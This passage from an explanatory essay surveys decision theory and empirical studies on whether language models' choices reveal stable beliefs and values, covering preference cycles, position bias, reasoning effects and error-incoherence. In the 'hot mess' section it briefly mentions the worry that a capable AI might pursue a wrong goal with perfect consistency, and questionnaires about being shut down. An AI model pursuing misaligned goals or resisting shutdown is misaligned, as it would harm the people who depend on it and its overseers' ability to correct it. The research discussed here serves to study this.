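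The agent might also reason for a long time and still pick A, which is weaker evidence than picking B. Picking B rules out a desire only to favor A's name, whatever the agent believes about the children, because giving to A was a sure way to satisfy that desire. Picking A rules out a desire to help children only if the agent took the closed offices into account. An agent that missed them still gives A a probability of 0.9 and picks A for the children's sake. It would do the same at any probability above 0.6, so even if its trace gave the news partial weight, both desires would still fit the choice. The observer can therefore be no more confident that the agent doesn't care about children than that its reasoning joined the fragments.

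Asking the agent how likely A is to reach children may not settle the matter, because the question could remind it of the offices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test of whether a reported belief could be the one behind an agent's choices, whatever the agent wants. If choices depend on the world only through beliefs, then an agent's choices should be unrelated to the truth across cases where it has the same belief. Suppose a model reports a 0.5 probability that each charity on a long list reaches children, yet gives to 80 percent of those that do and 30 percent of those that don't. Its choices contain information that its reports lack, which no value function can explain if the reports are all it believes. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on beliefs they inferred from models' answers, and found that capable models' choices usually contained little extra information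 about the truth.

The test detects an agent whose choices draw on more beliefs than it reports, but it may miss one whose choices draw on fewer, such as an agent that overlooks the closed offices while choosing and remembers them when asked. An observer who needs to know whether the agent integrated its beliefs must use another check, such as adding the news about the offices to the prompt and seeing whether the choice changes.

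### Values in pieces

Values may come in fragments just as beliefs do. Elga and Rayo suggest an access table that lists values beside probabilities. Such a table can describe an agent, like this one, whose beliefs are fully joined but whose values are divided.

| Choice condition | Probability of reaching children | What the agent values there | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request describes the children | A 0.1, B 0.6 | Helping children | B |
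| The request describes A's long history | A 0.1, B 0.6 | Loyalty to A | A |

Recalling more facts would not make this agent's choices agree, because it already has the same information in both rows. It would need to consider both values at once. The theory doesn't determine how it would weigh them, just as it doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs an agent should give up. The agent might give the children a weight above 2/3 in one reasoning trace and below 2/3 in another, and its earlier choices need not show that either weight is wrong.

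Any pair of choices is also weaker evidence about an agent's values if those values may be fragmented. In the charity example, the quick choice of A fits either a wish to help children or a wish to favor A's name. The considered choice of B fits either a wish to help children or a wish to avoid well-known charities. If the agent has a single set of values, only the wish to help children fits both choices. If its values may differ between quick answers and reasoned ones, either wish behind the first choice can go with either wish behind the second, so four combinations fit. An observer can rule out the three combinations with different wishes only by arguing that the agent's values are probably the same in both conditions. That is the simpler explanation for most people most of the time, but it is an assumption that the agent's choices alone can't establish.

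Elga and Rayo also allow each row to contain a set of pairs, to represent an agent whose probabilities or values are indeterminate. When several value functions fit such an agent, the observer may not be missing any evidence. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy is real, such as "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". Where the evidence left open more than the agent's confusion could explain, he thought we hadn't found all the constraints on interpretation.

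In their companion paper, Elga and Rayo describe two attitudes a theorist can take to these tables. A realist thinks there is one table the agent really has. A modeler judges a table by how useful it is, and makes no claim about which one the agent really has. Stabilization makes sense on both views because it concerns which attributions fit. If long reasoning leaves a single candidate, a realist could say that we have found the agent's desire, while a modeler would say that one description now works better than the others.

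### When a complete ranking isn't enough

Suppose an agent has no fragments, so it has one probability function, one value function, and a consistent ranking of everything that could happen. In the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, even a full record of this agent's preferences is not enough to determine what it believes and wants.

Jeffrey assigns both a probability and a value to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own acts. A proposition's value measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. It is the average value of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true. Something already certain is no news, so its value is 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Ethan Bolker proved that if a ranking of propositions meets certain conditions,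 at least one pair of probability and value functions will produce it. These conditions include transitivity and Averaging, which requires that for two incompatible propositions, "one or the other" never ranks above both or below both.

But Bolker's theorem doesn't guarantee that only one pair will produce the ranking. Anyone who has one such pair can make others by choosing a number λ and applying two formulas:

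P′(x) = P(x) × (1 + λV(x))

V′(x) = V(x) × (1 + λ) / (1 + λV(x))

λ can be positive or negative but must be close enough to 0 to keep 1 + λV(x) positive for every x. If λ is positive, the new pair assigns more probability to good news and less to bad news, and it adjusts the values to compensate. This works because, for any x, P′ × V′ equals P × V multiplied by the constant 1 + λ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only these products, not how much of each product comes from belief and how much from desire.

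Suppose a charity's project may reach no villages, one village or two. An observer finds that the first pair in the table fits all the agent's preferences. The other two pairs come from setting λ to 1/2 and −1/2, with the values in the last pair rescaled to whole numbers.

| Pair | | No villages | One village | Two villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | Value | −1 | 0 | 1 |
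| λ = 1/2 | Probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| | Value | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| λ = −1/2 | Probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| | Value | −1 | 0 | 3 |

All three pairs give the same ranking of all propositions about the villages. For instance, an agent with any of them is indifferent between the news that the project will reach exactly one village and the news that it will reach none or two. But with λ = 1/2, the agent is an optimist who cares three times as much about the first village as the second, while with λ = −1/2, it is a pessimist who cares three times as much about the second as the first.

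The pairs also disagree about whether two villages are likelier than none. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that such disagreements are unavoidable in Jeffrey's theory, because any two different probability functions over infinitely many propositions differ on at least one comparison. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate the problem with a woman called Karla, who wants a successful career. There may well be a fact about whether she thinks it likelier that she'll succeed and it will snow in London, or that she'll succeed and it will snow in Copenhagen, but her preferences can't reveal it. The possible disagreement is small for things she hardly cares about or considers almost impossible, but can be large for things she cares about and thinks have a fair chance of happening.

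Even if a model joined all its beliefs and ranked every option perfectly, its actions would still fit many combinations of belief and desire. Fragmented beliefs don't cause this ambiguity, so joining them can't remove it.

An exception is an agent whose values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Every λ other than 0 then makes 1 + λV(x) negative for some x, so only the original pair remains. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unlimited values, and doubt even more that anyone must have them to have beliefs and desires.

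### Evidence from outside the choices

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does derive a single probability function from preferences. Its basic idea is that an agent who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another thinks the first event more likely. In the village example, the observer could let the agent choose between winning a small prize if the project reaches two villages and winning it if the project reaches none. The optimist would seem bound to bet on two villages and the pessimist on none.

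That inference assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent however many villages the project reaches, and that the agent learns nothing about the project's chances from accepting a bet. These are assumptions about the agent's values and beliefs, which the bets were meant to uncover. Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice mentions the objection that this includes an act that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object more generally that theories that fix an agent's beliefs either demand too much of its preferences or use information that an observer starting from behavior alone couldn't have.

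James Joyce proposed a more direct remedy in 1999: giving the observer a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent considers them. If that ranking meets suitable conditions, it and the agent's preferences together fix a single probability function, and fix the values apart from rescaling. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to ask it for probabilities. Smolin and Wilder found these to be fairly good measures of a capable model's beliefs. If the model in the village example puts the chance of two villages at 1/2, that supports the optimistic pair over the others. But the model has to give this probability under the same choice condition as its decision, since a model asked before it reasons may give the figure from a different row.

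An observer can also tell the model the probabilities, for example that A reaches children with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6. If the model accepts these figures, its choice depends only on its values. Helzner proved that adding choices with stated probabilities makes an agent's values recoverable in principle. In simulations, however, the estimates of those values were less than 1 percent narrower than with the same number of ordinary choices. Helzner leaves open whether better-chosen gambles would help more, but the result suggests that a desire that could be identified with enough data may remain unclear with any realistic amount.

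Even a complete record of what an agent chooses and observes would leave some ambiguity about what it believes and wants. Elliott reconstructs an argument of Lewis's about possibilities that neither an agent's options nor its evidence ever distinguishes. Suppose B's project could reach children in three such ways. One attribution gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both cases the total probability is 0.6 and the probability-weighted average value is 7, so both always predict the same donations. But the agent values the third way most under the first attribution and least under the second.

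Lewis counted only the attributions that fit the agent's actions and would be reasonable for someone who had lived that agent's life. This works fairly well for people, because we know a good deal about what people tend to want. It also works for animals, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, because an observer can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing and infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. We are much less sure which drives, if any, to assume in a language model. Few people would give money to a charity simply because its name is famous, so an observer could reasonably rule out that desire before seeing a person make any choices. But if a model has read charity A's name thousands of times more often than charity B's, the observer has to consider that desire possible until one of the model's choices rules it out.

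## Whether models' choices become more consistent when they reason first

The charity example assumed that at least one set of values fits the agent's choices, but sometimes none does. Suppose a model picks charity A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each charity had a score for how much the model valued it, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Unless the model's beliefs or values changed between questions, no set of values fits all three choices, and reasoning would have to remove the cycle before it could narrow down what the model wants.

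### From single choices to a ranking

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The money pump is a practical argument for having transitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it would pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It would then have C again and be three cents poorer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a language model trades on someone's behalf, a cycle like this lets others take that person's money.

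Transitive choices always yield a ranking, as long as the agent can compare every pair of options. When there are no ties, the options can be ranked by how many others each one beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A's count is higher. This ranking agrees with every choice, but it doesn't measure how much better one option is than the next.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Researchers usually handle this by giving each option a score and assuming that, when the model compares two options, it adds random noise to each score and picks the higher total. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-known version, the chance of picking A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Researchers then choose the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

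If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the model picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and if it is 2 points higher, 88 percent of the time. So a model that picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time, should pick A over C 88 percent of the time. If it picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, its preferences contain no cycle, but no single set of scores with this kind of noise fits its choices.

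### Do larger models have more orderly preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety used a scoring model of this kind to analyze forced choices between statements. They found that choices a model had made independently were highly consistent with one another, and more so in larger models. They concluded that models have their own value systems and do more than repeat biases in the training data.

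*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that a good fit to a fixed list of statements isn't enough, because real values should carry over to new cases. The study varied how strongly the main consideration applied in some of the same statements. Suppose a model would rather have a charity vaccinate 100 children than have a museum reopen. It should also prefer 200 vaccinations to the reopening. If it prefers 200 vaccinations to 100, and 100 to the reopening, but the reopening to 200, its preferences form a cycle. The original list couldn't reveal this cycle because it didn't include 200 vaccinations.

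By this test, current models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 percent for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent. These results don't refute the trend in *Utility Engineering*, which spans many models and measures something easier, but they do mean that scores fitted closely to a model's past choices describe those choices better than they predict new ones.

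### Moral choices without reasoning

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs fell into seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The models had to reply with only "1" or "2". The researchers read off the probability that each model gave to each token, instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers.

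Seven kinds of wrong can be paired in 21 ways. The researchers assembled six sets of pairs, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off. The researchers ran three tests on each set of choices.

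| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One order, loosely followed | A single ranking agrees with every choice at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One order, decisively followed | A single ranking agrees with every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of orders | The model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each answer | 13 of 60 |

The choices contained no cycles in 36 of the 60 sets, compared with about one set in 400 if a model settled each of the 21 pairs by a coin toss. But the models rarely followed their rankings firmly, and GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight decisive sets. The rankings may also be weaker evidence of moral priorities than they seem, because people had rated the physical harm examples as more serious than the disloyalty examples at every level of severity. A model could rank harm above disloyalty simply because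 the harm examples were worse.

A model can pass either the loose test or the mixture test while failing the other. Suppose a model always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. It passes the loose test because the ranking x, y, z agrees with its choice on every pair at least half the time. It fails the mixture test because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z, so a model that drew complete rankings would always pick x over z.

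Suppose that each time a model chooses, it draws one of three rankings with equal probability: x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y. It then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x two times out of three each. Its majority choices form a cycle, so the model can look incoherent even though each choice follows a coherent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785.

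The order in which the two wrongs in a pair appeared had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues made 30 comparisons between the two orders, one for each model at each level of severity. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or, where cycles in the choices prevented a ranking, changed the cycles. In 8, it changed whether a single ranking fitted the choices. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least serious. People also reverse moral judgments when the order of presentation changes, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models do so more.

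In Elga and Rayo's access table, each order of the two options would have its own row, because the order is part of the choice condition. Many of these models ranked the options differently in the two rows. The question's content was the same in both, so a newly recalled fact is unlikely to explain the difference.

Averaging a model's answers can hide inconsistency among them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the loose test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can turn a failure on the mixture test into a pass but never the reverse, because an average of several mixtures is also a mixture.

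The researchers switched reasoning off because they could not obtain token probabilities after a model had reasoned. They list the effect of reasoning as an open question, and cite two 2024 papers as evidence that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities of the first token didn't match the answers models gave in full text. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered political questions differently in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Both findings suggest that a one-token answer is a poor predictor of a longer one, but neither shows that the longer answers were more consistent with each other.

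### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's cycles come from switching between several consistent rankings. They gave seven open models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. Two tasks had factual answers, asking which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. A third asked which of two jokes was funnier. The fourth asked which of two people a runaway car should hit, and was based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

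The researchers first tested whether one set of scores with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. Under any scoring model of the kind described above, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this rule were larger than noise would produce. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time.

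They then fitted a statistical model with up to five sets of scores. For each answer, it draws one set with probability equal to that set's weight, then either tosses a fair coin or makes a Bradley–Terry choice using those scores. The coin toss allows for cases where the AI model treats the options as equal.

To summarize the result, Chawla and colleagues compute an effective component count, which is roughly the number of rankings in regular use. If the weights are π₁, π₂ and so on, the count is

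exp(−(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + …)).

If one ranking has all the weight, the count is 1. If two rankings have half the weight each, it is 2, and if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. People's answers to the car dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, for a count of about 2.6. The ranking with the most weight prioritized protecting vulnerable people, such as children and pregnant women, and the next prioritized people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

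The count depends only on the weights, not on how much the rankings disagree, so two almost identical rankings with equal weights would also give 2. On the car dilemmas, the models' counts ran from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which always favored vulnerable people, to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the remaining pairs, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. A fit with several rankings usually predicted as well as or better than a fit with one, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. On jokes and city populations, it had little or no advantage, although most of the AI models had ranking counts well above 1 on both. So a high count alone is weak evidence that an AI model switches between rankings.

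Some of the seven models reasoned before they answered, and others answered directly. The researchers read each reasoning model's answer after its trace, but never ran the same model with and without reasoning. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 14B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, because DeepSeek made the former by training a 14B Qwen model on output from its own larger reasoning model.

| Task | Count for Qwen 2.5 14B (answers directly) | Count for DeepSeek-R1 14B (reasons first) |
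|---|---|---|
| Car dilemmas | 2.81* | 4.89 |
| Half-lives | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| City populations | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| Jokes | 1.88 | 1.64* |

*The fitting procedure failed at least one of its reliability checks.

The reasoning model used more rankings on one task and slightly fewer on the other three. The one large difference, on the car dilemmas, depends on an unreliable fit for Qwen and a count for DeepSeek near the maximum of five. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings faithfully but did worse with five. DeepSeek's training also changed much more than whether the model reasons, so these counts can't show whether reasoning adds or removes rankings.

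The factual tasks show that a model can use more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. Denver came 41st of the 50 cities by population in the ranking that DeepSeek-R1 14B used most, but third, almost level with New York, in two others with a combined weight of 0.41. The model's answers look more like those of an agent with two belief fragments about Denver than one whose wishes about Denver's size change. It used both fragments even though it could reason before each answer.

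A moral or aesthetic choice could split in the same way. If a model sometimes protects an executive and sometimes doesn't, it may value status only some of the time, or its values may be steady while its beliefs about how much an executive's death would harm other people vary. As with the kidney test, we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

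Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets of choices could come from a mixture of rankings, while Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict choices better than a single ranking. These results conflict less than they seem to.

Chawla and colleagues test which of two approximations predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues test whether any mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities almost exactly. A mixture can therefore predict a model's choices better than one ranking does and still miss the exact probabilities. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues can fit would pass Wasson and colleagues' test, because adding random noise to a set of scores amounts to drawing complete rankings at random, and a fair coin toss is the same as drawing a ranking or its reverse with equal probability.

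The two studies also combine their data differently. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, and most sets failed the mixture test. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled from four wordings and both presentation orders. If a model follows one ranking when physical harm appears first and another when it appears second, its pooled answers look as if it picks between the two rankings at random, even though the order determines which one it uses. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies even within a single wording and order, so differences between prompts can't explain all of them. But those differences may explain some of the inferred rankings, and Chawla and colleagues suggest extending their method to account for presentation order.

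This affects how much an observer can learn about a model's desires. If the prompt determines the ranking, someone who knows the prompt can predict the choice, and each row of the model's access table has one clear ranking. If the model draws a ranking at random, its next choice is uncertain even to someone with a complete description of the situation. A reasoning trace could then help by showing which considerations the model had in mind when it chose, but neither study examined the content of the traces.

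The studies also had no models in common, collected answers differently, and required rankings of different lengths. No one has applied both methods to the same choices, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

### The same models with and without reasoning

Buchanan and Foster made the comparison those studies lack. In their main experiment, 12 models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return might vary). The models answered with a single letter. Their choices were far more consistent than the moral ones. Across the 12 models, between 86 and 100 percent of the triples that could reveal a cycle were consistent.

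Part of the reason may be that two numbers fully describe an investment, so a model can rank investments by a simple rule. The researchers also averaged each model's answers over both presentation orders before looking for cycles, so a habit of favoring the first option couldn't create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues treated the two orders separately.

Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values an investment at

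V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. A higher β means the model demands more return for the same risk. The logarithm of the odds that it picks the first option is then

α + κ(V₁ − V₂).

The number κ measures how closely choices follow V, much like α in Helzner's simulations. Here, α is instead a bonus that the first option gets for being first.

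An appendix reports a repeat of the experiment with four small models, which had to explain their reasoning before choosing. Each cell below gives the value without reasoning, then with it. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many points of V better the second option must be for the model to be equally likely to pick either.

| Model | κ | β | α | α ÷ κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
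| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.172 → 2.628 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Mistral's Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.384 → 1.520 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Google's Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.717 → 2.134 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.305 → −1.141 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

Reasoning made all four models' choices follow V more closely, though Gemma 2's hardly changed. Leaving aside the effect of the options' positions, Llama's chance of picking an option with a V 10 points higher rose from 60 to 86 percent. An observer would therefore need fewer choices to estimate Llama's attitude to risk.

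That attitude to risk also changed, but not in the same direction for every model. Suppose one investment offers a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 20, and another offers 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. Under the formula, a model prefers the riskier one if its β is below 0.0087. Going by the estimates in the table, reasoning would move Llama and Ministral from the safer investment to the riskier one and Gemma 2 from the riskier to the safer, while Qwen would prefer the riskier one either way. The menu states the return and risk of each investment, so these changes probably don't come from facts that the models recalled while reasoning. Reasoning seems to have replaced one risk attitude with another, which doesn't by itself make a model's preferences more stable.

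The effect on position bias was worse. When two options were equally good, Llama picked the first option 54 percent of the time without reasoning and 93 percent with it. If reasoning simply amplified every influence on the choice, some increase in α would be expected, but the last column shows that position's influence also grew relative to V's in all four models. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a trace might introduce a new bias or rationalize one the model already has. They don't report examining the traces for either.

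Qwen's result needs more caution than the others. Its bias seems to flip from the first option to the second when it reasons, but the researchers had chosen those menus to estimate risk aversion precisely. When they drew the menus at random instead, Qwen had a bias of −0.97 without reasoning, so changing the menus moved the estimate almost as much as reasoning did. For Llama, Ministral and Gemma 2, the random menus gave about the same bias as the chosen ones, which makes their increases with reasoning more credible. The results for the reasoning runs have no margins of error.

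Position bias matters mainly when a choice is close. When seven open models chose without reasoning, position never decided between two investments if one had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14 percent of the pairs in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42 percent of the pairs that the formula rated as equally good. Unfortunately, an observer also learns the most about a model's values from close choices. Seeing a model give up a little return for a little safety reveals much more about its attitude to risk than seeing it take an investment that is better on both counts.

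The experiment measures consistency in a narrow sense. The appendix doesn't report whether reasoning created or removed preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that always picked the first option would make perfectly repeatable choices without revealing any preference between investments, so greater consistency doesn't by itself make a model's desires more definite.

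Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a β of 0.0045, with extra training to treat identical options alike. On new menus, they recovered a β of 0.00456, and the model split its choices between identical investments almost evenly. A model's weights can therefore encode a precise attitude to risk that is fairly unaffected by the position of the options, which written reasoning failed to produce in the same model.

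The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from *Incoherent Values?*, which concludes that reasoning matters more than size for coherence. Its result may differ from the investment study's partly because it includes much stronger models. GPT-5.4 learned to reason through extensive training, while an 8-billion-parameter model told to explain its choice may do little more than justify it.

The measures also differ. *Incoherent Values?* checks whether a model still prefers an option after the option improves. A reasoning trace can help here by comparing the improved option with the original. It helps less when two options are almost equally good, which is when an option's position in the prompt has the most influence. Reasoning could make a model's preferences carry over better to new cases while leaving its close choices sensitive to the prompt. A study of the same strong model on both kinds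 of choice would test this.

### Short choices and long answers

A longer answer differs from longer reasoning, but it also gives a model more room to bring considerations together. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether the values behind a model's short choices match those in its long answers. They used five families of small open models, each before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model's behavior to suit people's preferences.

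For the short choices, the models picked one of two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing goes with values such as honesty and courage, and not disclosing with privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, a method that rates video game players from the results of team matches, to estimate how much each model favored each of 301 values. They treated the values behind each action as a team, and the team behind the chosen action as the winner.

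For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with those that reflected their most preferred values. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled the values in each argument. The earlier a value appeared on average, the higher it ranked.

The two rankings correlated only weakly, though alignment training modestly improved the match. Rankings from long answers of different lengths also generally correlated weakly, but answers with 10 arguments agreed better with answers with 20 than either did with answers with 5. This could be because a model's priorities settle as it writes more, or because a list of 5 arguments leaves out most of the 301 values, so each value's average position depends on fewer examples.

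The weak match between short choices and long answers has several possible causes too. One ranking comes from the actions a model chose, with no mention of values, and the other from asking the model to put its preferred values first. A model could favor privacy in its decisions and still open a list of arguments with honesty. The scoring methods also differ, and GPT-4o may have mislabeled some of the arguments. The study shows that a model's apparent values depend on how researchers ask about them. None of the models wrote a private reasoning trace before choosing, so the study doesn't test whether reasoning first would bring the two rankings closer.

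One pattern in the long answers resembles the joining of separate values. In its short choices, Qwen 2 7B ranked respect and trust well above avoiding conflict. When it wrote an argument for letting a friend's bad behavior pass, which would avoid a conflict, it added that doing so could erode respect and trust in the friendship. The long answer included both considerations, while a one-word answer would have shown only which one the model favored. But the long answer also made avoiding conflict harder to rank, because the argument for it included a reason against it.

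## Whether longer reasoning makes models' errors and answers more variable

A model that chooses differently between two investments on different attempts may only be undecided, since there is no correct answer. Exam questions and programming tasks have correct answers, so researchers can test whether a model that fails will fail the same way each time. A model that keeps making the same mistake looks more like an agent with a settled but wrong belief or aim than a model whose mistakes vary does.

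Jascha Sohl-Dickstein raised this question in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which proposed that more intelligent agents behave less consistently. This contrasts with the familiar worry that a very capable AI will pursue a wrong goal with perfect consistency, for example by paving the Earth with paperclip factories. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often inconsistent and undermine themselves. The post also reported a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behavior. Entities that ranked high on intelligence tended to rank low on consistency.

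Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

If a model answers the same question many times, its error has two parts. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far its individual answers typically fall from that average. With squared error, total error equals bias² plus variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error, summed over a set of questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if the errors are entirely consistent and 1 if they come entirely from variation between attempts.

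On a two-option question where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that is right a share p of the time has an average score of p. Its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so here it equals p, the share of right answers.

| Right answers out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
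|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row gives the same answer nine times out of ten, so its answers vary less than those of the model in the middle row, yet its error-incoherence is much higher. Error-incoherence describes only a model's errors, and the last model's single error departs from its usual answer.

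Equally accurate models can also differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly half the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 if its wrong answers all fall on one option, and about 0.67 if they spread evenly over all three wrong options. Or suppose a model answers two questions with two options each. If it always gets one right and the other wrong, its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each right half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5. When error-incoherence rises while accuracy stays level, the errors have spread out, either across wrong options or across questions.

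Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these are now well behind the best models. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (a general knowledge exam), SWE-bench (bugs to fix in real software projects), and questionnaires on topics such as being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the two exams, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and three attempts with each, so their variance includes differences caused by the choice of examples, which shouldn't matter.

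On the exams, they mostly asked the three commercial models to give a probability for each option, which lets a model express doubt without changing its answer. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, and found the same overall pattern with squared error. The table above applies almost directly to SWE-bench, because each bug comes with several unit tests, small programs that check the repaired code, and each test either passes or fails.

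### Three results about length

Hägele and colleagues first sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions to address. The rise was almost identical across Qwen3 model sizes, although the larger models were more accurate. Models were less accurate on the questions with long reasoning. In the two-option example, lower accuracy reduces error-incoherence, so the increase isn't an automatic result of more mistakes.

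Model size mattered less than reasoning length. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models made less consistent errors, though this trend was noisy.

The second comparison kept the question fixed. The researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length, and did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, meaning that its failures were less predictable.

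In the third comparison, the researchers varied how much reasoning they requested. On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets made models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Since total error also fell, variance must have shrunk proportionally more than bias in those models. The effect on error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and naturally short attempts.

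Asking a model for more reasoning usually makes its errors slightly more consistent, but an unusually long trace is a sign that the answer is less repeatable. Statements such as "longer reasoning makes models more incoherent" don't distinguish between these cases.

Combining separate attempts reduced error-incoherence much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that is right half the time, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Averaging can't help a model that is wrong every time. As Hägele and colleagues note, it is also impractical for many real actions, because an agent that has sent an email can't replace it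 with the average of ten versions.

### Symptom or cause

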